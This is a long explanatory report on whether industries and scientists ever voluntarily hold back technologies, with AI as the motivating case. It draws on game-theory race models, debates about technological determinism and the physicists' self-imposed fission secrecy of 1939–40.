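# Does technology ever slow itself down? The historical record of voluntary restraint and what it means for AI

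## What would count as a technology slowing itself down

Technological restraint is the choice not to develop, release or fully use a technology that is feasible and would benefit whoever makes the choice. Sceptics argue that no industry willingly makes its own product less effective, because a company that did so would lose customers to a rival. Much of this doubt now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 a researcher left the AI company Anthropic, warning that the technology might doom humanity. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) responded in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that AI companies lack both the will and the means to limit the harm they do, and that their leaders will drop any promise once it becomes inconvenient. When several of those leaders asked the US government for limits that autumn, the Newsday columnist Michael Dobie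 (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, supposed that none of them would give up a chance at riches and power unless all of them did. There are similar forecasts about humanlike behaviour, meaning output that suggests a person, such as claimed feelings or a personality. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), says the most likely future is one in which the most powerful technology companies push humanlike design to its limit.

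Whether the sceptics are right that technology never slows itself down depends a good deal on what counts. A determined sceptic can describe any firm's reason for holding back as a hidden gain, and then no example could refute the claim. Counting everything that nobody has built as restraint makes the claim fail just as easily. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and gave as one example of a neglected invention a machine that spreads caviar on roads. She conceded that no serious believer in inevitable progress has such machines in mind. A useful test has to exclude inventions like the caviar spreader but allow for firms that hold back from mixed motives.

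Voluntary restraint also requires that people have a choice. Technological determinists deny this, holding that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order whatever people choose. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, found a similar assumption in the testimony of AI companies.

### Delay, abandonment, caps and withholding

People use "slowing down" to mean at least four different things. A delay makes a technology arrive later. Its most visible form is a moratorium, an announced, temporary halt to a kind of research or product. A milder form is pacing, which in AI means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

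The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of a technology that can't be undone once it exists. People in the model learn about its dangers both by developing it further and by letting time pass. Irreversibility makes development risky, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if they learn that the dangers are worse than expected.

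Abandonment means ending the work with no plan to resume it. Outsiders sometimes can't tell it from a long delay unless the work restarts.

A performance cap is a limit that makers place on what their product can do, although they could make it do more. The product stays on sale, and research may continue as before. Caps are easy to confuse with damaged goods, which a maker deliberately worsens to sell more cheaply beside the full version. The difference is that under a cap, nobody can get the full version at any price.

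Withholding means finishing a technology but not releasing it to the public. It need not slow development, because the maker can keep using what it has built. Dobie reports a widespread belief that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far stronger than those they have released. If so, the companies have limited what they sell, but their research may be moving as fast as ever.

Discussions of AI often mix these up. Grace uses "slowing AI" to cover any drop in the general speed of progress, any shift of effort from risky work to other work, and any halt to a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, commented that the examples in Grace's essay seemed quite different in nature and that not all of them were really about slowing down. His objection is fair if "slowing" is taken literally. A laboratory that moves half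 its staff from building stronger models to testing them employs as many people as before, and may spend as much. But the stronger model will probably arrive later, which is what Grace cares about. Specifying what slowed in each case (the research, the product's arrival, its performance or the public's access to it) avoids the confusion.

### Alone, by agreement or by law

Unilateral restraint means holding back alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes two versions of it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The first, "burning a lead", is when a company that is ahead of its rivals slows down for as long as its lead lasts. The second, "dropping out of the race", is when it slows down knowing that it will fall behind. Burning a lead requires a much smaller sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence against the sceptic. It is also limited as a safety measure, because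 the company gains only as much time as it was ahead.

Coordinated restraint means holding back by agreement with rivals. It removes much of the commercial penalty for holding back, since customers cannot buy a better product from a rival. It also makes defection possible, which means breaking the shared restraint to gain an advantage over those who keep it. An industry may try to prevent defection through self-regulation, with rules that it sets and enforces on itself.

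*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay on an online forum, sorts AI slowdowns by whom they affect, and so separates government enforcement from voluntary coordination and from individual withdrawal. A government ban applies to everyone, or at least to a large group, whether or not they agreed to it or care about the danger. A voluntary pause meant to reduce risk can include only people who already worry about that risk. Carlsmith instead groups regulation with agreements as "collective" restraint, because part of a state's job is to solve coordination problems that private parties will not solve by themselves. That grouping makes sense for someone who wants to know how to slow AI, but the sceptic's claim is about willingness, and a company that obeys a ban has not shown that it is willing to slow down.

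Restraint is voluntary when those who would have gained from the technology choose to hold back and no law requires them to, even if they act under public pressure or the threat of a law. This definition is broad because few companies hold back without any pressure, and a stricter one would exclude most of the evidence along with the doubtful cases. This report therefore has to consider how strong the pressure was in each case.

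Many cases mix the three kinds. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) noted that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, yet their leaders' proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation. Dobie found the appeal to government odd, since people who pose a threat rarely ask others to stop them. The appeal is also hard to classify, because a company that asks for a law to bind itself and its rivals does so voluntarily, but any restraint that follows is legally required, and development need not slow until the law passes.

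### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a weapon and a chatbot.

1. Was the technology feasible and tempting?
2. Who chose to hold back?
3. What did it cost them?
4. How long did it last, and why did it end?

These four questions resemble the method of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, records the key actors, the value they resisted, the period and the explanation. The main difference is that AI Impacts requires the motive to be concern about harm to others, or about risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. The four questions allow any motive, because motives are usually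 mixed and hard to document, and what someone gave up is easier to check.

To see how the questions apply, suppose a firm makes saws for cutting stone. Its engineers have built and tested a saw that cuts twice as fast, and its sales staff expect the new model to add $10 million a year to profits. The faster saw also throws up far more dust, which drifts into the streets around every stoneyard, and the firm keeps selling the slower one.

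The tests show that the fast saw was feasible, and the sales forecast shows that the firm had a commercial reason to make it. If the saw had kept breaking down, or if stonecutters had had no use for the extra speed, the firm would have given up nothing by not selling it. Records from before the decision are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, because a firm that failed to build something has an incentive to claim that it held back on principle.

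The restraint was unilateral if the directors decided by themselves, and coordinated if every saw maker signed a pledge. If a ministry banned dusty saws, the firm merely complied. If the ministry only threatened a ban, the choice was still voluntary, but the ministry deserves some of the credit.

The cost looks like $10 million a year, but one has to subtract whatever the firm gained by holding back, such as goodwill or avoided lawsuits. The cost also depends on rivals. If none of them can build a fast saw for three years, the firm is using up its lead, but stonecutters will keep buying the slow saw because there is nothing better. If a rival already sells a fast one, the firm may lose far more than forecast.

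Now suppose the firm starts selling the fast saw after four years. Perhaps its engineers have invented a hood that catches the dust, so the delay served its purpose. Or perhaps a rival brought out a fast saw and the directors gave in. The delay lasted four years in both cases, but the lessons for anyone thinking of copying the firm are nearly opposite. Suppose instead that parliament outlaws dusty saws in the fourth year. The firm's restraint then stops being voluntary on the day the law takes effect, even though the firm still doesn't sell the fast saw.

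### Less effective for whom

The dust is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make, sell or buy the product. Externalities explain why a technology can be profitable for its maker and still do more harm than good overall. Say the fast saw earns the firm its $10 million a year and saves stonecutters another $5 million, while the dust costs the neighbours $20 million in illness. The firm and its customers gain $15 million, but everyone taken together loses $5 million, a loss that wouldn't appear in the firm's accounts.

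If courts made the firm pay for the illness, the fast saw would lose the firm $10 million a year, and leaving the saw in the workshop would be ordinary prudence. Liability works this way only while the maker is able to pay. Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) put the question of dangerous technologies in its modern form, addressed this limit in a note quoting David Forrest's analysis of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Under strict liability, where a maker pays for harm whoever is at fault, no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop the technology. In practice a firm cannot lose more than it owns, and beyond that point a larger catastrophe costs it nothing more. Joy concluded that Forrest's analysis left only government regulation as protection, which he did not find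 reassuring.

Grace argues that if an AI system would probably destroy the world, including its builders, then it is no more useful to them than any pointless gadget, and declining to build it takes no self-sacrifice. But the builders have to recognize the danger. A builder who thinks the risk is imaginary will still be fully tempted to build the system, and so will one who expects the harm to come much later than the rewards.

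A technology can be "less effective" for some people and more effective for others. A car that cannot go above a moderate speed is worse for a driver in a hurry, but it may well be better for pedestrians, cyclists and people sleeping near the road. A chatbot that refuses to help make a poison is less effective for the person asking but more effective for the intended victim. Buyers can also change their own idea of a good product. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether the flights run on time and do not crash. By that standard, giving up some speed for safety does not make an airliner less effective.

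So the sceptic's claim is strongest when it concerns how well a technology works for paying customers, because competitors can offer to improve that. A maker that holds back for the sake of outsiders has to disappoint its customers.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, when Wired magazine published the essay in April 2000. It expanded a short talk from October 1999, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The essay was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy singled them out because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a self-copying organism or machine could spread from a single accident. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while knowledge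 alone might be enough to create the new dangers. And companies had taken over from government laboratories and were doing nearly all the work, under what Joy called "manifold financial incentives and competitive pressures".

Joy rejected other responses to the danger. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. He thought defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, would be at least as hazardous as the things they guarded against. The remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

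Joy's proposal is a case of abandonment, and it starts earlier than most proposals, with the research that comes before any product. It would need all three kinds of restraint at once. Joy wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal cost. Humanity would have to agree on what to give up, and inspectors would have to check compliance. Joy expected this to be harder than verifying arms control, because the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses, which would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

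Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. By his account, the Americans had concluded that they would be safer without weapons that others could easily copy. This makes the example less helpful, because it leaves open how tempting the weapons still were.

Critics replied within weeks. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. A sceptic might add that Joy had not relinquished anything. At the end of the essay he is still working on more reliable software, convinced that this makes the world safer. He would stop if his conscience required it, and could "imagine such a day may come".

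Joy did not think the course was already fixed. Joy thought the greatest risk was perhaps an arms race over the new technologies. Habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know" could start one even without a wartime enemy, and "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it".

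## Why competition is expected to defeat restraint

The race that Joy fears nobody can end has a standard model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two firms have each finished the same risky product, and each must decide whether to release it, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows what one firm earns, and the same payoffs apply to its rival.

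| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Firm releases | 5 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a firm earns 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, the firm earns 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing earns more either way, so both firms release and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not help, because a firm that trusts its rival to keep the promise still earns more by breaking its own.

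### When the rivals meet again

Most competitors face each other more than once, and that changes the result. Suppose the two firms play the same game repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each holds back until it catches the other releasing, then releases in every later round.

Whether this works depends on how much the firms care about later rounds. The discount factor, d, is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. If d is 0.9, a profit of $10 million next round is worth $9 million now. An impatient firm has a low d, and so does one that expects to go bankrupt soon.

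It also depends on how long a defector can get away with it. Let k be the number of rounds before the rival notices. A firm that always holds back earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A defector earns 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the rival notices cheating after one round, d must be at least 0.5, so restraint can last even between firms that value next round's profit only half as much as this round's. If noticing takes two rounds, d must be at least about 0.71, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. A firm with a d of 0.9 will keep the bargain if its rival would notice cheating within six rounds, but not if noticing takes seven.

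Restraint is easier to maintain when rivals can detect breaches quickly. A firm can see a rival's new product as soon as it goes on sale, but may not learn of work in the rival's private laboratory for years. Two firms might therefore keep an agreement not to sell something but break one not to research it.

The formula shows when restraint can last, but restraint may still fail under those conditions. If each firm expects the other to release in every round, both will do so, because neither can do better by holding back alone. Restraint also fails if both firms know which round is the last. Both will release in that round, since no later round remains in which to punish a breach. Because they will release in the last round whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

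A larger prize also makes restraint harder to sustain. If the payoff from releasing alone were 21 instead of 5, the right-hand side of the formula would rise to 18/20, and d would have to be at least 0.9 even if the rival noticed after a single round. If the first release captured the market for good, there would be no later rounds, and the firms would be back in the one-round game. Many people expect advanced AI to be a prize of this kind, so they are more pessimistic about restraint in AI than in ordinary industries.

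### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

In the release game, the product itself poses no danger to the firms. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that even when a technology could kill its developers too, fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to make them careful.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.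 Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

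With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. The teams in this model don't fully restrain themselves, even though neither would be worse off if both did.

The other cases have longer formulas. With μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

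| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every column here. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two. Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout.

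Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. The same limit applies to a company "burning a lead" on caution. Public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge, but at lower enmity it can be safer, as the table's last two rows show.

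In the release game, by contrast, more information made restraint easier. The two results are compatible because they concern different facts. Knowing whether a rival has broken an agreement helps, while knowing how close the rival is to winning usually hurts. It may be hard to get the first kind of information without the second, since an inspector who looks for forbidden work will probably also see how advanced the permitted work is. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy about capabilities can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

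The model is limited as an argument against restraint because its teams can slow down but cannot leave the race or sign agreements. They also race only once, so nobody can punish a team that cheats. Armstrong and colleagues did not think that real teams were stuck like this, and they suggested mergers, joint projects and agreements as ways to move away from the equilibrium. Even within the model, competing teams all choose complete safety without any agreement when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ is at least en.

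### Inventions made more than once

Both models have a fixed number of players. Technological determinists argue that even if every known rival held back, somebody else would soon make the same invention.

Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

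The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous. In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single discoverer. People close to a discovery often drop the work when they hear that someone else has made it, so no second discovery is recorded.

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly extended the argument from single inventions to the order in which they appear. He used an archaeologist's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Their order was almost the same in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that similarity follows from logic, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. The list also leaves out inventions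 made in only one region, which would be the best evidence against a fixed order.

Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War. Secrecy kept nuclear scientists in different countries apart, yet six teams independently found the formula for the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. Four treated it as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. For Kelly, this shows that the general idea of an invention is inevitable while its specific form is not. At least 23 inventors made incandescent bulbs before Edison, so somebody was going to make electric light, but the bulb's shape and the filament's material could have been different. This distinction matters for restraint because many performance caps concern an invention's form, such as a car's top speed, which may not have been inevitable even if the car was.

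### How often it happens

Lists of examples show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. The patent scholar Mark Lemley wrote in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found near-simultaneous invention in almost all of them. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by the essayist Brian Potter, found a lower rate. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for independent attempts at each. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious effort to build one. In 72 cases, or 38%, there was more than one success or near-success.

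Ordinary discoveries are far less likely to be made independently by someone else. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts to measure the rate in scientific papers and settled on about 2–3%. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure before publishing it, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance of somebody else making a given discovery were 2–3% each year, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody else had made it after 20 years.

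But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in the same field drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy illustrated important work with a 10% chance of discovery each year, at which the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concluded that major advances in science and technology have a lot of redundancy, while minor ones have little. The ideas most easily lost are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

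Given these numbers, refusing to work on a famous technology is unlikely to stop it but may delay it. At 10% a year, a lone inventor who gives up has roughly even odds of postponing the invention by more than six years. One biographer estimates that relativity, Kelly's example of a genius running ahead of the field, would have arrived at least ten years later without Einstein. Quitting would do much less to delay a technology that several rich companies are already racing to build.

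More importantly, the yearly chance of a discovery depends on how many people are trying to make it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, made this point in arguing against governments that wanted to save money by funding only one team per problem. He wrote that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", and that if funders kept cutting the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Merton thought this would be a loss to science, but it also suggests that having fewer people work on a dangerous technology could delay it.

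### From inventions to inevitability

Some philosophers and entrepreneurs have turned this history into a general claim about the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the racing model with two others, proposed a "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

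The conjecture sets no date, so a delay of a century is consistent with it. It also concerns capabilities rather than specific technologies, so a society could gain a capability through a safer technology than the first one available. Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as certain. He allowed that it would be false if people never developed some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. Permanent restraint would be such a case, so the conjecture assumes that it won't happen and gives no independent reason to believe so.

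Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. As evidence, they pointed to simultaneous invention and to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had both developed irrigation, currency, bureaucracy and monumental buildings despite being apart for more than 10,000 years. They also estimated that the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before GPT-4 was trained.

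Barnett and colleagues knew that nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples, and their answers narrowed their claim. On nuclear power, they replied that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well and cost little more. A country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. They thought nuclear weapons were the fairer test because these have no such substitute, and many countries built them anyway.

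They accepted that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" but argued that it is too early to tell. Cloning people would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

Under Barnett and colleagues' narrower test, attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages to those who adopt it and no close substitute provides the same capability. They believed that AI able to replace human workers would meet both conditions. But they conceded that delaying such a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and that only giving it up entirely seems to be beyond human control.

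They also cited failed prohibitions as evidence. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, however, a government was trying to stop other people from using something they wanted. These cases show how hard it is to restrain unwilling people, but they offer little evidence about whether people who could build a technology might choose not to.

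### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) compared the Mechanize argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. Drago agreed that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but argued that at any given stage people can choose what to work on first, and that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He too has a commercial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people instead of replacing them.

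Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals that could pull a cart. Drago found this unconvincing because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts. He added that an ancient Greek machine for tracking the heavens had no equal until at least the fourteenth century, and that nobody could reproduce Roman concrete for almost two thousand years.

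These examples seriously weaken the claim that inventions follow quickly once their preconditions are in place, but they are not examples of restraint. There is no sign that anyone in Mesoamerica wanted to build carts and decided against it. No neighbour with carts put pressure on those without them, so the case can't show whether people would have resisted a technology their rivals were using.

Drago's example of renewable energy bears more directly on the narrower test. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power for years before either could compete. Costs fell as production grew, and renewable energy now competes with fossil fuels on price. People created this substitute on purpose, whereas Barnett and colleagues treated the existence of a substitute as a given. A technology that passes their test today might therefore fail it in 20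 years. Time is the difficulty for AI, because renewable energy took decades to become competitive, and Drago himself worried that AI meant to assist workers will lose its market if automation comes first.

His remaining examples, such as the Moon landings and the donations that started OpenAI, are cases of speeding up a technology. They show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. But one determined government or a few rich donors can speed up a technology, whereas slowing it down requires nearly everyone who could build it to hold back.

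Drago also argued that the thesis cannot be falsified. If people develop a technology, the thesis's defenders can say it offered a decisive advantage. If people don't, the defenders can say the advantage was not decisive or not enough time has passed. This is a fair complaint about the image of the stream, which allows for a delay of any length. It is partly fair about cloning, where Barnett and colleagues cited the slow payoff to explain why an apparent exception does not count. But their narrower test can be falsified if one judges the advantage in advance. Suppose records from the time show that a government expected a weapon to give it a quick and overwhelming advantage, knew of no substitute, and still decided not to build it. If its rivals also held back and nobody had built the weapon 50 years later, that would count against the test.

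### The version that survives

The broad form of determinism does not hold up. Some inventions came centuries after they were possible, and most ordinary discoveries have no one else about to make them. Merton, whom determinists like to quote, thought that the inevitability of a discovery depends on how many people are looking for it.

One inventor who holds back rarely prevents an important invention. If Alexander Graham Bell had abandoned his patent application, Elisha Gray would still have had a telephone. This is a serious problem for any scientist or company that plans to set an example and hopes others will follow.

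The fact that people invented the same thing independently does not show that all the inventors together could not have held back. Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone, so we cannot tell from their case what would have happened if everyone in the field had agreed not to. A list of inventions that people made twice can include only things that people wanted to make. If every capable inventor declined to build something, it would not be on Ogburn and Thomas's list, however many of them had the idea.

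Barnett and colleagues' case for AI has the same gap. They warned that a country that rejected AI would soon fall far behind the others, but this is true only if the others adopt it. In the release game, their argument applies to a firm that holds back alone and earns 0, but not to two firms that hold back together and earn 3 each.

Their narrower test is still a reasonable warning. A quick, overwhelming advantage corresponds to the game with a payoff of 21 for releasing alone, where even a small delay in noticing a breach can ruin an agreement. But the test predicts only that restraint will be hard to sustain, and how hard depends on the number of players and how well they can watch each other. An agreement has better prospects if the technology needs a few enormous factories that rivals can count from the air. Joy was worried about technologies that might require only knowledge, because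 almost anyone could develop one and nobody would notice until the work was done.

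## Scientists who paused their own research

Sixty years before Joy called for limits on the pursuit of knowledge, a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery from spreading. They worked in the few laboratories that could have made it, and no government had asked them to hold back. Biologists have since tried similar restraint with recombinant DNA, bird flu, edited human embryos and mirror bacteria. Scientists compete less for customers than for priority, the credit for being first, and whoever comes second gets little credit.

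### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, started worrying in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split other atoms. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

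News that uranium atoms can split reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious approach was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and prepare for it.

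On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one about to do the crucial experiment. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but added that nobody had decided anything yet and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. In March, after weeks without a cable, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

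The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. On 31 March the group cabled a plan to Paris and to Britain. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt established priority, but the journals would wait to print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan removed much of the personal disadvantage of secrecy, and it attracted wide support. Two prominent British physicists promised to help, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

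Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". In a letter of 19 April he accepted an agreement in principle but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that newspapers and journals were already explaining how uranium might release energy, and wrote that these were his only reasons. His collaborators later remembered others, which Weart collected. They had feared that someone else would publish first, and that without priority they would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only known backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A news agency had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

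This was the release game again, with scientists competing for priority instead of profit. Everyone would have noticed a breach as soon as the journal appeared, but any punishment would have come too late, because whoever publishes a discovery first keeps the credit for good. Szilard argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would eventually have to give in, because Columbia could read the French results without revealing its own. Fermi was unconvinced, and Columbia published too. On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

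Szilard kept trying. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that a later halt to some publications might serve as "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued. Szilard proposed a special fund to compensate young physicists for the publications they gave up. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard. Louis Turner of Princeton then agreed to hold back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium.

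The system became nearly complete in June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's route because they had not connected it with fission. With no government officials taking part, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him uranium papers before printing them, and his committee passed the sensitive ones to a limited circle. The committee promised to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates.

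Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed the cooperation of only one country's editors, and partly because the German army was overrunning France. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The secrecy was voluntary until the US government took over the work and made secrecy compulsory. The physicists withheld their results so that Germany would not get the bomb first. This delayed the credit they received, but it did not slow the technology, and nobody meant it to. Szilard was asking the US government to pay for fission research at the same time.

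#### The German graphite

Weart thought the withheld carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured high absorption in graphite. Germany gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes Germany's dependence on heavy water from Norway to Bothe's error.

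Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime data and reached a different conclusion. Bothe's graphite contained more boron, which soaks up neutrons, than any Fermi considered. Modern values put its neutron absorption at about 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how readily nuclei capture neutrons), compared with 4.1 for the purified American graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. By early 1942 the German army knew about the impurities but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the best raw material, since January 1940, and its steelmakers needed whatever coke was available.

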